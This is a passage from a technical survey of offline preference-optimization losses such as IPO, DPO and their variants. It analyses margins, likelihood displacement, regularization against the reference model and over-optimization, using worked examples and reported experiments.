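Here f is an increasing function and α sets the strength of the offset. With α = 0, the loss is the same as DPO's. The paper's example of a strong preference is one against a harmful or toxic response, for which the offset should be large. A positive offset keeps the gradient strong until the margin is around Δ/β, but no finite margin minimizes the loss. The offset therefore delays saturation but doesn't set how much probability the rejected output keeps.

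In the main experiments f is the logarithm, which makes the offset negative whenever the scores differ by less than 1. For a score difference d and α = 1, the initial slope is −β·d/(1 + d), compared with −β/2 for DPO. With the scores from the stress example, the slope would be −0.09β for the stretching pair and −0.41β for the alcohol pair. Training would push the harmful answer down 4.5 times as strongly as the harmless one, but less strongly than plain DPO would. In the film-review task the scores ran from 0 to 2, so the offset could not exceed log 2, or 0.69. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to pairs with close scores.

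Amini and colleagues tested the offset method on toxicity with GPT-Neo 2.7B, using prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. They varied β and looked for the best combinations of low toxicity and low KL divergence. With 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, all of the best combinations came from the offset method, which cut toxicity almost by half while DPO hardly reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the offset method's share fell to 57%. Its advantage seems to be faster learning from limited data. The results measure average toxicity, not how often the worst continuations remained.

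The results were weaker on summaries of Reddit posts, where human quality scores set the offset. In direct comparisons on 100 prompts, the offset method beat DPO 48% to 62% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. With so few prompts, only the 62% result is clearly different from an even split.

The method needs a graded score for every pair, from raters or from a classifier. Raters could provide it with little extra effort by marking an answer as slightly, clearly or much better, and Amini and colleagues recommend collecting such judgments. When they enlarged the offsets by raising α in the film-review task, the model scored better but moved further from the reference model.

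#### Margins from the model's own scores

Sun and colleagues avoid the extra scores. Their method, γ-PO, calculates a gap g for each pair from the model under training, as βh in the DPO version. It subtracts a separate target γ_i from each gap inside the logistic loss. Before each update it chooses the targets by minimizing the average of

−log σ(g_i − γ_i) + λ·KL(p ‖ uniform)

where p is the list of targets in the batch, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term favors lower targets, most strongly for pairs with small gaps, and the second keeps the targets similar. Clear pairs therefore end up with larger targets than close ones.

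This way of representing severity is circular because the target depends on what the model has already learned. In the DPO version, every gap is zero at the start, so the alcohol pair and the stretching pair begin with the same target. Their targets diverge only as the model learns different gaps for them. If the model is slow to learn that an answer is dangerous, the method treats the pair as ambiguous and lowers its target.

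Sun and colleagues designed the method for noisy labels, where caution about close pairs makes sense, and it seems to help there. When they applied it to SimPO, the variant without a reference model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.1% to 39.0% with Qwen2.5 7B and by 6.5 points with Mistral 7B. The average gain across their benchmarks and four base models was 4.4%.

#### Stronger training on close pairs

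*Margin Adaptive DPO* does the reverse and strengthens training on close pairs. It first trains a reward model and then multiplies DPO's loss on each pair by

w = σ(c·g)/σ(g)

where g is the reward gap. The coefficient c is above 1 for gaps below a chosen threshold and below 1 for larger gaps. With a gap of 0.5 and c = 3, the weight is 1.3. With a gap of 10 and c = 0.2, it is 0.88. If the reward model strongly disagrees with the label, the weight is 1, which keeps a mislabeled pair from dominating training.

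The paper's formula for the optimal value of βh, c·g, holds only for gaps below the threshold. It would cut the target for a clear pair with a gap of 10 to 2, but a later proof in the same paper implies that above the threshold, the weight of 1 on reversed labels changes the optimum to log[σ(c·g)/σ(−g)]. For that pair, the optimum is 9.9, almost the same as without any weighting. If all the labels on a pair agree, the weight changes only how fast the margin grows, because multiplying DPO's loss by a positive number doesn't give it a finite minimum.

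The experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries. Another language model judged the results, and the scores are wins minus losses. The method beat IPO by 65 to 68 points and DPO by 31 to 35, but it beat β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch, by only 2 to 11. Almost all of the gain came from the close pairs. A version that only strengthened the close pairs beat the untrained model by 80 to 83 points. A version that only weakened the clear pairs beat the untrained model by 48 to 52, not far above DPO's 42 to 45.

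These results are hard to reconcile with those of Sun and colleagues, who improved a model by weakening the close pairs. One possible explanation is that the labels came from different sources. Human raters labeled the summarization data and recorded how confident they were, so a close pair there may contain a subtle but real difference. Sun and colleagues took their labels from a reward model's scores, so a close pair may reflect little more than that model's error. If so, the best weighting for overall quality depends on how reliable the close labels are. That weighting may not be the best for safety, because an answer that endangers someone needs a different margin from a summary that leaves out a detail, even when both labels are certainly correct.

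## What a fixed margin leaves uncontrolled

The margin doesn't determine a pair's combined probability, so IPO can bring a pair exactly to its target margin while the preferred output becomes less likely. The loss on that pair also doesn't depend on which other outputs gain probability.

### One equation for two probabilities

If training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor k, the trained model's log-odds become log[kπ(y_w)/(kπ(y_l))]. The factor cancels, so h stays the same.

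Suppose the reference model gives two outputs a probability of 0.2 each and spreads the remaining 0.6 over others. At τ = 0.1, the target of 5 nats makes the preferred output 148 times as likely as the rejected one. Many models meet that target, including these three:

| Trained model | Preferred output | Rejected output | All other outputs | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
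| The pair keeps its combined probability | 0.397 | 0.0027 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| The pair loses probability to all other outputs in proportion | 0.02 | 0.00013 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| The pair loses probability to one output that started at 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00013 | 0.98 | 1.38 |

IPO's loss on the pair is zero in every row. In the last two rows, about 0.38 of the probability has moved from the pair to other outputs, and the preferred output is a tenth as likely as before training.

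Asadi and colleagues describe the problem as underspecified because zero loss gives one equation for two unknown probabilities. In their example, the reference probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs are 0.02 and 0.01, and the loss is zero when the preferred output is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, with both outputs more likely than before, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005, with both less likely. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last number, which would make the ratio 5.) IPO's target limits how far apart the two probabilities move, but they can still rise together until they add up to 1, or fall together without limit. DPO also leaves them free to rise or fall together.

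### How a preferred output loses probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* to describe training in which the average log-probability of the preferred outputs falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

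Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to interference between training examples or between the tokens of an answer, or to the initial supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues observed it when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers, and also in models that had not undergone supervised fine-tuning, so none of these causes is necessary.

Razin and colleagues base their own explanation on how a language model computes logits. Each token has a vector, its unembedding, and the text so far has another, the hidden embedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. If training could change only the unembeddings, a step that widens the margin would raise the preferred token's logit, lower the rejected token's by the same amount and leave every other logit unchanged. They prove that the preferred token can't lose probability then. For the same reason,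 a single pair can't cause displacement in the bandit experiments of Azar and colleagues, which train a separate number for each output.

Real training also moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which changes the logit of every token. In an invented example of what can go wrong, each unembedding has two numbers, the first of which measures how affirmative the token is, and the rater prefers "No" to "Never".

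| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit after one unit step |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−2, 0.5) | −1.75 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes (not in the pair) | (2, 0) | +2 |

The difference between the two unembeddings is (1, 0.5), which points toward "Yes". The margin grows by 1.25 nats as intended, but "No" loses probability and "Yes" gains it. Tokens with similar meanings have unembeddings that point in similar directions, so their difference can point in a very different direction from either one.

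For longer answers, the hidden embeddings along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues summarize their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred output, and H_l the same sum for the rejected output. Then

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score means the model represents the two outputs more similarly and predicts more displacement. Hidden embeddings of different answers usually have positive inner products, so the score also tends to be high when the rejected output is the longer one.

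This theory covers IPO as well as DPO. For a single pair, the embeddings determine whether the preferred output's probability rises or falls at a given moment, and the slope of the loss determines only how fast. IPO's slope reaches zero at the target, which stops any displacement caused by that pair. A small target therefore limits displacement indirectly, but it doesn't reverse a fall that has already happened, and updates on other pairs can continue the fall.

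### Displacement measured under IPO

Razin and colleagues repeated most of their DPO experiments with IPO. In the one-prompt experiment, they trained models for 100 steps to answer whether they agreed with a statement. The IPO runs used a regularization strength of 0.01, which sets a target of 50 nats in the notation of Azar and colleagues. With stronger regularization, the log-probabilities hardly changed. Each fall in this table is the largest between any two steps, averaged over runs.

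| Model, preferred over rejected | Largest fall of the preferred token, DPO | Largest fall, IPO | Net change by step 100, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.89 to 0.74 | +0.79 |
| OLMo 1B, No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | 0.88 to 0.01 | not among the largest gains |
| Gemma 2B, Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.07 to 0.06 | +0.91 |
| Gemma 2B, No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.62 to 0.59 | +0.85 |
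| Llama 3 8B, Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | 0.99 to 0.95 | +0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.91 to 0.66 | +0.88 |

In five of the six IPO settings, however, the last column shows that the preferred token ended well above its starting probability, and the fall was a temporary dip or a partial decline from a peak. The exception is OLMo 1B with "No" preferred over "Never". After 25 steps, "Yes" had gained 0.50 on average, which is a catastrophic displacement. By step 100, most of the probability had moved to lowercase "no" with a leading space, a harmless change of spelling.

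The falls are smaller with IPO than with DPO in five settings, but this isn't a fair test of the two losses. Razin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for IPO because higher ones made training unstable, so the model had less opportunity to change in 100 steps.

Their experiment on refusals is closer to practice. They took about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and had instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B each write two answers to every prompt. They labeled refusals as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. Both models already refused often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. One pass of DPO over the training prompts lowered Llama's refusal rate on them from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the only aim of the training was to make the models refuse.

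Those percentages are for DPO. Razin and colleagues report that IPO can reduce a model's refusals in the same way. They also measured how the log-probabilities of preferred outputs changed under both losses.

| Training | Gemma 2B, DPO (nats) | Gemma 2B, IPO (nats) | Llama 3 8B, DPO (nats) | Llama 3 8B, IPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59 | −73 | −48 | −66 |
| All pairs, plus a supervised term | +20 | +10 | +29 | +20 |
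| Human-labeled refusal against compliance | +55 | +27 | +25 | +26 |
| Only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −46 | −46 | −28 | −29 |

On the full data, preferred refusals lost at least as much log-probability under IPO as under DPO. If IPO's margins reached their target of 50 nats, the rejected outputs lost roughly 120 nats. The differences between IPO and DPO are uncertain, with only three runs per setting and standard deviations of up to 22 nats, but the finite target didn't prevent the fall. The data mattered far more than the choice between IPO and DPO, since preferred outputs gained probability under both when each pair contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer.

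The last row shows that displacement can occur without harm. A drop in the preferred output's probability does no damage if that probability goes to other refusals. The filtered data contained only about 18 pairs per model, with scores adjusted for answer length. The preferred outputs still lost 28 to 46 nats of log-probability, but filtering prevented the drop in refusals, and with DPO it raised refusal rates by more than the supervised term did.

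When Razin and colleagues added the supervised term to IPO, they gave it a weight of 1,000, compared with 0.1 or 1 for DPO, because IPO's loss is on a much larger scale. At a target of 50 nats, the squared loss starts at 2,500, while DPO's starts at 0.69.

All of these IPO results come from training with weak regularization. They show that IPO can displace preferred outputs, but not how often it does so at the 5-nat target used in many other experiments.

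### Why IPO's penalty is not a KL penalty

As the derivation noted, the squared penalty in IPO's loss measures the variance of the log-ratio s(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], whereas the KL divergence is its mean over the model's own outputs. If both outputs in a pair are independent draws from μ, the distribution that produced the data, then

average of h² = 2·(variance of s over outputs drawn from μ)

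When all the outputs in the data become less likely by the same factor, s falls by the same amount for each of them, which changes its mean but not its variance. If the data in the first example contain only the two outputs, equally often, the variance is 6.25 for all three models, while the KL divergence ranges from 0.26 to 1.38 nats.

Tang and colleagues find that the choice of outputs used to compute the penalty matters more than whether the penalty is a mean or a variance. If we compute the squared penalty on outputs sampled from the model under training, and hold those samples fixed while taking the gradient, the result points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. IPO instead computes the penalty on a fixed dataset, so its penalty may not rise when the trained model starts to produce text unlike anything in that dataset, whereas a KL penalty would.

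In one constructed example, reducing the squared penalty increases the KL divergence from the reference model. Outputs are points on a line. The reference distribution has three peaks, at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the data come from three narrower peaks at randomly chosen positions. The trained model is the reference distribution shifted sideways by an adjustable amount. The squared penalty and the KL divergence are both zero without a shift, but the squared penalty also has local minima at other shifts, some of them far from zero. Gradient descent that starts near one of these minima can settle there while the KL divergence stays large. Preference training starts at the reference model, where the two penalties behave alike, so this problem is a greater concern for long or weakly regularized runs.

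Measurements on a summarization task fit this account. Tang and colleagues trained models with the squared loss at several regularization strengths and measured both the squared penalty (half the average of h²) and the KL divergence. With strong regularization, the two rose together. With weak regularization, the squared penalty grew quickly and no longer predicted the KL divergence well. Where the two were well correlated, the squared penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3, and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 32 nats. Both grew by a factor of about 100, so the KL divergence was about ten times larger but not proportionally more variable, although Tang and colleagues interpret these ranges as much larger variation in KL. The difference in size still matters because, at the upper end, a typical margin on the dataset's pairs was only about 2.5 nats, while the model had moved about 32 nats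 from the reference model on its own outputs.

### Outputs that the data never contain

If the data covered every possible output, the probabilities could not all fall, because they must add up to 1. Displacement is therefore possible only because some outputs are missing from the data. The uniqueness theorem of Azar and colleagues does not cover this case, in which the IPO loss can have infinitely many minima.

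Suppose outputs A, B and C start out equally likely, and the dataset compares only A and B, with A always preferred. At τ = 0.1, every model that makes A 148 times as likely as B has zero loss, whether C's probability is 0.001 or 0.999. The loss doesn't determine which of these models training reaches. If each output has its own logit, training raises A's by 2.5, lowers B's by 2.5 and leaves C's unchanged, so C's probability falls from 0.33 to about 0.08. If the outputs share weights, C's probability could end up almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

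In their scaling-law paper, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on a small tree of possible sequences with a single preference pair. All three methods moved probability to sequences outside the pair. Real datasets contain many more pairs, but usually only one for each prompt. Whether a language model does better depends on what it learns from similar prompts.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a formal difference between training on fixed pairs and RLHF. They use the idea of coverage, which measures how well the data represent the outputs a model might come to prefer. With data drawn from the reference model, global coverage means that for every possible model π and every output,

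π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ C

for some constant C. It holds if the reference model gives every output a probability of at least 1/C. Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee a result close to the optimum. RLHF that generates new text during training needs the bound only for models within a limited KL divergence of the reference model.

RLHF applies its KL penalty to responses sampled from the model being trained, whereas IPO computes its loss only on the responses in the preference data. Suppose the data compare only A and B, and the reference model splits its probability between them and never produces C. A model that gives C half of its probability and keeps A and B at the target ratio has zero IPO loss but an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. RLHF training would sample C from this model and apply the penalty.

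Real language models have global coverage because a softmax gives every response a nonzero probability. But the coverage constant can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. If the reference model gives response C a probability of e^(−200), which is ordinary for a long answer, the KL divergence in this example is about 100 nats instead of infinite, and the IPO loss is still zero.

Moving probability to unseen outputs can improve a model. Song and colleagues point out that when both answers in a pair are mediocre, a good model should make both less likely and favor a better answer that isn't in the data. A network that generalizes well from the comparisons can do this, whereas a lookup table can make a bad output more likely by mistake. Asadi and colleagues also observe that the best models usually come from raising the probability of some unseen answers, and that raising the probability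 of the preferred output doesn't always help. A remedy that forbids all displacement could therefore also prevent some improvement.

### Constraining the probabilities themselves

Asadi and colleagues add the missing second equation. Their method, first called C-3DPO and later C2-DPO, requires

φ(π(y_w)) + φ(π(y_l)) = φ(π_ref(y_w)) + φ(π_ref(y_l))

for some function φ that always increases or always decreases. The two probabilities can't then both rise or both fall, so a positive margin forces the preferred output up and the rejected output down. With φ(z) = z, the pair keeps its combined probability, as in the first row of the first table. The preferred output can gain at most what the rejected output had.

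The version that performed better in their tests uses φ = log. It adds the penalty λ(s_w + s_l)² to DPO's loss, where s_w and s_l are the log-ratios of the two outputs. In the main experiments λ was 0.0002, so the penalty is mild when the log-ratios move only a little. But if the log-probabilities of both outputs fall by 50 nats, the penalty reaches 2, about three times DPO's starting loss.

If enforced strictly, the logarithmic constraint can be impossible to satisfy. A 5-nat margin would require each output's log-probability to move by 2.5 nats, which multiplies the preferred output's probability by about 12. If that probability starts at 0.2, this would put it above 1. Long answers rarely reach this limit because their initial probabilities are so small.

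Asadi and colleagues note that the penalty also works with other losses, and combining it with IPO's leads to a method that already exists. SPPO (self-play preference optimization), as they describe it, gives each output a target of its own, +1/(2β) for the preferred one and −1/(2β) for the rejected one. Its loss can be rearranged:

(s_w − 1/(2β))² + (s_l + 1/(2β))² = ½(h − 1/β)² + ½(s_w + s_l)²

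The first term on the right is half of IPO's loss with a target of 1/β, and the second is the logarithmic penalty. At β = 0.1, the log-probability of the preferred output should rise by 5 nats and that of the rejected output should fall by 5. These separate targets remove the freedom IPO leaves for both log-probabilities to shift together, but they are as arbitrary as IPO's target.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the logarithmic version of C-3DPO scored higher than DPO, SPPO and two other remedies on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in multi-turn conversations. With a 13-billion-parameter model, it also beat DPO.

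#### Changing the divergence

The 2026 version of the work, *C2-DPO*, attributes displacement to the regularization. It shows that DPO's loss can also be derived from a modified RLHF problem whose KL penalty covers only the outputs in the dataset. It also shows that both outputs of a pair tend to lose probability at that problem's optimum.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to other penalties. The KL divergence is the average of t·log t over the reference model's outputs, where t = π(y)/π_ref(y), and one can replace t·log t with another function f(t). The average of t over all outputs must be 1, so t can't fall for every output. But if the penalty covers only the outputs in the dataset, t for each of these can move to the value where f is lowest, and the unseen outputs can take the remaining probability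 without adding to the penalty. For t·log t, that value is 1/e, or about 0.37. Pipano and colleagues prove that if some unseen output has at least as high a reward as those in the data, every output in the data ends at no more than 37% of its reference probability.

They therefore look for functions whose minimum is at t = 1 or above. Their choice, ½(log t)², gives a method called SquaredPO, with the loss

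−log σ(β·log(t_w)/t_w − β·log(t_l)/t_l)

Unlike DPO and IPO, this loss depends on the level of each probability. If the preferred output falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its term is −23β instead of DPO's −2.3β. The expression log(t)/t, where t is the ratio of an output's probability to its reference probability, peaks at t = e, so making the preferred output more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference no longer lowers the loss. The rejected output's probability also needs to fall much less than under DPO. At β = 0.01, a fall to a hundredth of its reference probability brings the model's predicted preference to 99% if the preferred output's probability is unchanged. DPO would need a margin of 460 nats to reach the same preference.

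Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes (epochs) over the data and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the starting model. They included χPO, a related method whose function has its minimum at t = 0.57.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

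SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but it hardly improved on the starting model. All three methods used standard DPO settings, so tuning might help. Preferred outputs still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred outputs whose probability fell in the first epoch, 4.2% kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 99.6% under DPO. The condition on f is necessary to prevent displacement, but Pipano and colleagues have not proved it sufficient, and they did not test IPO.

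#### Adding a KL penalty back

Another approach is to keep the dataset for learning preferences and control distance from the reference model with a separate term. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* maximizes

α·(average log π(y) over preferred outputs) − (1 − α)·(average log π(y) over rejected outputs) − β·KL(π_ref ‖ π)

In its experiments, a model needs the KL term when it learns from rejected outputs, but not when it learns only from preferred ones. Lowering the probability of a rejected output doesn't determine which other outputs gain probability, and the KL term shifts it back toward outputs the reference model already produced. The term is the same reversed divergence that Fisch and colleagues use, and estimating it doesn't require new text from the model being trained.

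Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, trains on the fixed pairs with DPO's loss. It uses the KL divergence in the usual direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), and estimates it from text that the model generates during training. On Reddit summaries, HyPO achieved a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence than DPO. It needs no reward model or new labels, but unlike DPO and IPO, it requires generating text during training.

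## Quality against distance from the reference model

IPO can meet its target margin on every pair while the KL divergence from the reference model keeps growing. A model has to move away from the reference model to improve, but this drift becomes over-optimization when moving further makes the model's answers worse. The question is whether IPO's finite target prevents or at least delays that decline.

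The usual test is to train models at several regularization strengths, save copies during training, and estimate each copy's KL divergence from the reference model and the quality of its answers. Quality is usually measured as the share of answers that a judge prefers to some fixed alternative. When over-optimization occurs, quality rises with the KL divergence, peaks and then falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton charted this hump for RLHF in 2023 and fitted it with the formula

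gain in quality = d·(a − b·log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b come from the data. If d* is the distance at the peak, the gain as a fraction of the peak gain is (d/d*)·(1 − log(d/d*)). A model has 85% of the peak gain at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence, 61% at four times the peak's KL divergence, and none at 7.4 times. Going past the peak by a given factor therefore loses more of the gain than stopping short of it by the same factor.

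In RLHF, the decline in quality comes from errors in the reward model. DPO and IPO don't use a separate reward model, so it wasn't clear in advance that quality would rise and then fall in the same way.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries

In their scaling-law paper, Rafailov and colleagues ran a large early test of all three losses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They tried seven values of β for each loss and model size, and trained each of the 63 configurations for one pass over the data. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

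All three losses produced the hump, and the RLHF formula fitted it when win rates replaced rewards. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data don't favor one over the other.

IPO looked best of the three. At the same β, it generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO or SLiC, and it seemed less prone to over-optimization. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted much further than the larger ones and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. With 256 comparisons, though, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a small decline could go unnoticed. Rafailov and colleagues found the hump again with Gemma 2 2B on the Anthropic dialogues, but they ran only DPO and SLiC, so their evidence for IPO's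 advantage comes only from the Pythia runs.

Many runs peaked early. Most of the weakly regularized ones were at their best after a quarter of the data, about 180 steps at their batch size of 128. The learning rate had reached its full value only at step 150. No pair had yet come up twice, so repeated training on the same pairs can't explain the decline that followed.

Rafailov and colleagues blame answers that the data never contain. Besides the many minima of the loss, they suggest a mechanism that works token by token. A model trained this way implicitly gives every unfinished answer a value, which depends on all the tokens that could come next:

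V = β·log(average of e^(v/β) over next tokens drawn from the reference model)

Here v is the value after adding a particular token. Suppose every token should have a value of 0, but the model assigns 1 to an unfamiliar token that the reference model would choose 1% of the time. Then V is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. With weak regularization, a single mistake can dominate the estimate, and the error carries back to earlier tokens. This would explain why runs with a small β deteriorate so soon, but this is an interpretation, and the experiments don't isolate the effect.

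Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs with a positive margin tracked the win rate closely, so neither could be used to predict the decline. With IPO, that share had a weak positive relationship with the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. A developer therefore has to find the peak by judging the model's own answers rather than by checking whether the margins have reached their target.

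Likelihood displacement wasn't a reliable warning either. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted quality against the fall in the preferred outputs' log-probability, they found the same hump-shaped curve, with quality improving at first as the preferred outputs became less likely and then declining. They also couldn't attribute the decline to long summaries, because the 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimized when they added a length penalty.

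### Equal β is not equal regularization

The same β regularizes IPO more strongly than DPO. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, where IPO's target is 1/β, DPO with a given β behaves like IPO with half that β when the margin is near zero. If 80% of raters agree in the earlier two-output example, IPO's optimal margin at β = 0.1 is 6 nats, and DPO needs β = 0.23 to have the same optimum as IPO. At 99% agreement, DPO needs β = 0.47 to match IPO at β = 0.1. IPO's lower KL divergence at equal β is therefore roughly what we should expect from the loss functions alone.

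IPO's better results could therefore mean that it gives better answers at the same KL divergence, or that both losses follow the same curve and IPO stops at a lower KL divergence. Suppose they share a curve, and at some β IPO ends at the peak while DPO ends at four times the peak's KL divergence. By the formula above, DPO then gets 61% of IPO's gain, but a DPO run with a larger β would have matched IPO exactly.

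The lack of a decline at 6.9 billion parameters also fits a shared curve, because the seven values of β may not have taken IPO far past the peak. A loss that stays near the reference model could still be useful to someone who can try only a few settings. But that is an argument about convenience, and its strength depends on which values of β they would have tried.

### Comparing peaks instead of settings

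Tang and colleagues compared six losses, including DPO's, IPO's and SLiC's, while controlling the definition of quality. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to choose between summaries, relabeled the training data with its choices and used the same model as the judge. Each training run lasted 20,000 steps, with a check every 2,000. The values of β ranged at least from 0.01 to 100.

For every loss, quality again rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model. The peaks were similar in height and came at similar KL divergences, but at different values of β. The squared loss and the truncated quadratic did best at β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. The paper elsewhere gives a best value of about 1 for DPO, so the size of this difference in β is uncertain. We would expect this pattern if the losses share the same curve of quality against KL divergence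 and β sets how far along it each loss moves the model.

Models trained with IPO's squared loss stayed closer to the reference model than those trained with DPO only when β was large. At small β, their KL divergences were nearly the same. Tang and colleagues connect this with the weak link between IPO's penalty and the KL divergence far from the reference model. The size of the target margin may also contribute. At β = 0.01 the target is 100 nats, and a pair whose margin has reached 20 nats still has 80% of its initial slope under IPO and 90% under DPO. Until the margins get much larger than that, the two losses affect training in nearly the same way.

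In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels. Google's PaLM 2 model compared the resulting summaries with those of the supervised starting model on 2,000 examples. Almost all the losses did best at β between 0.1 and 1, with similar peak win rates, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. Direct comparisons between the losses at β = 0.1 were mostly even. The margin of error is about 2 points, so a large advantage for IPO would very likely have shown up.

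These experiments are the best evidence against the claim that IPO gives better answers at the same distance. Their weakness is that the trained models had well under a billion parameters, whereas IPO's advantage in the Pythia runs was clearest at 6.9 billion. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), which uses IPO for its experiments, relies on the same finding. It says its conclusions should carry over to other losses to some extent because IPO and DPO had similar trade-offs.

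### Curvature, coverage and longer training

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, reach a conclusion more favorable to IPO. Their theory asks how close a trained model π comes to the model π* that minimizes its loss. If the average loss is within ε of the minimum, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2)·(Cε/c)

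The constant c is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises as the margins move away from their optimal values. The constant C measures coverage by limiting how much larger the model's squared errors can be on outputs that π* would produce than on outputs in the data. R is an upper limit on the size of the margins.

Curvature matters because training only approximately minimizes the loss, and where the loss is flat, a small error in the loss can correspond to a large error in the margin. As a function of βh, IPO's loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere. DPO's curvature is σ(βh)·(1 − σ(βh)), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and shrinks roughly like e^(−βh) as the margin grows. A nearly minimal loss therefore constrains the margin much more tightly under IPO than under DPO. Coverage is a separate problem because C multiplies the error under either loss, and IPO's curvature can't supply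 information about answers missing from the data.

Agarwal and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, using Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge the results against the starting model's summaries. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first, and quality peaked around step 2,000. It then collapsed under DPO, while IPO kept most of its gain. By the end, the average margin was 73 nats under DPO and 4.7 nats under IPO, and the curvature of DPO's loss had fallen to 0.00066. Both losses lowered the log-probability of the preferred and rejected outputs, but IPO lowered it far less.

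The logistic loss collapsed with or without a reference model. The squared loss was stable in both cases, though consistently better with the reference model. The stability therefore seems to come from the squared loss and its finite target, not from the reference model.

The comparison plots quality against training steps, so it doesn't show which loss is better at the same KL divergence. The settings also favored IPO's stability. Agarwal and colleagues tried β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, then showed DPO at 0.1, where it did best, and IPO at 0.5, though the choice of β made no significant difference to IPO. Near a margin of zero, these settings regularize IPO ten times as strongly as DPO. In Tang and colleagues' first experiment, most losses peaked at a β of 10, far above all three values. The experiment does support the claim that IPO's quality depends less than DPO's on when training stops, which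 is an advantage for anyone who can't repeatedly pause training to judge samples.

It is harder to say how much of this the theorem explains. The theorem bounds the distance to the loss's own optimum, and DPO and IPO have different optima, so IPO could come very close to a worse one. The main version also assumes that a single model minimizes the expected loss on every pair at once. For IPO, this requires preference probabilities to rise linearly with differences in reward, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model. The earlier example of three outputs in a fixed order violates this assumption.

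The bound requires R to be at least four times the size of any log-probability, so a summary with a probability of e^(−40) makes R at least 160, and e^160 is about 10^69. The bound is useful for identifying what matters, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a real model.

Even a small value of KL(π* ‖ π) would not rule out frequent bad outputs. A model that imitates π* half the time and writes nonsense the other half has a divergence of only 0.69 nats, because the divergence averages over the outputs of π*, which contain no nonsense. Song and colleagues use the KL divergence in the other direction, which averages over the model's own outputs, including the nonsense. This is one reason their negative result about IPO is compatible with a reassuring bound for the squared loss.

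### Newer models and other ways to limit the decline

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the losses on newer models and tuned each one separately, which avoids the problem of comparing them at the same β. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. The tests included Reddit summaries by Llama 3.2 3B, with GPT-4o judging 500 of them, and more general tasks for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Every other loss did about as well as DPO or worse.

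This makes it less likely that Tang and colleagues missed an advantage for IPO just because their models were small. But it concerns only peak quality, and IPO's quality could still decline more slowly past the peak.

Adjusting β separately for each pair is another way to improve the trade-off, besides setting a finite target. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) do this with DPO's loss in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. They estimate how the model would behave if it had trained with a slightly smaller or larger β by moving its logits slightly away from the reference model's or toward them. If the log-odds of the preferred output rise steadily as β falls, the pair gets the smaller β. If the log-odds fall steadily as β falls, the pair gets the larger β. Otherwise, β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting point for the next step.

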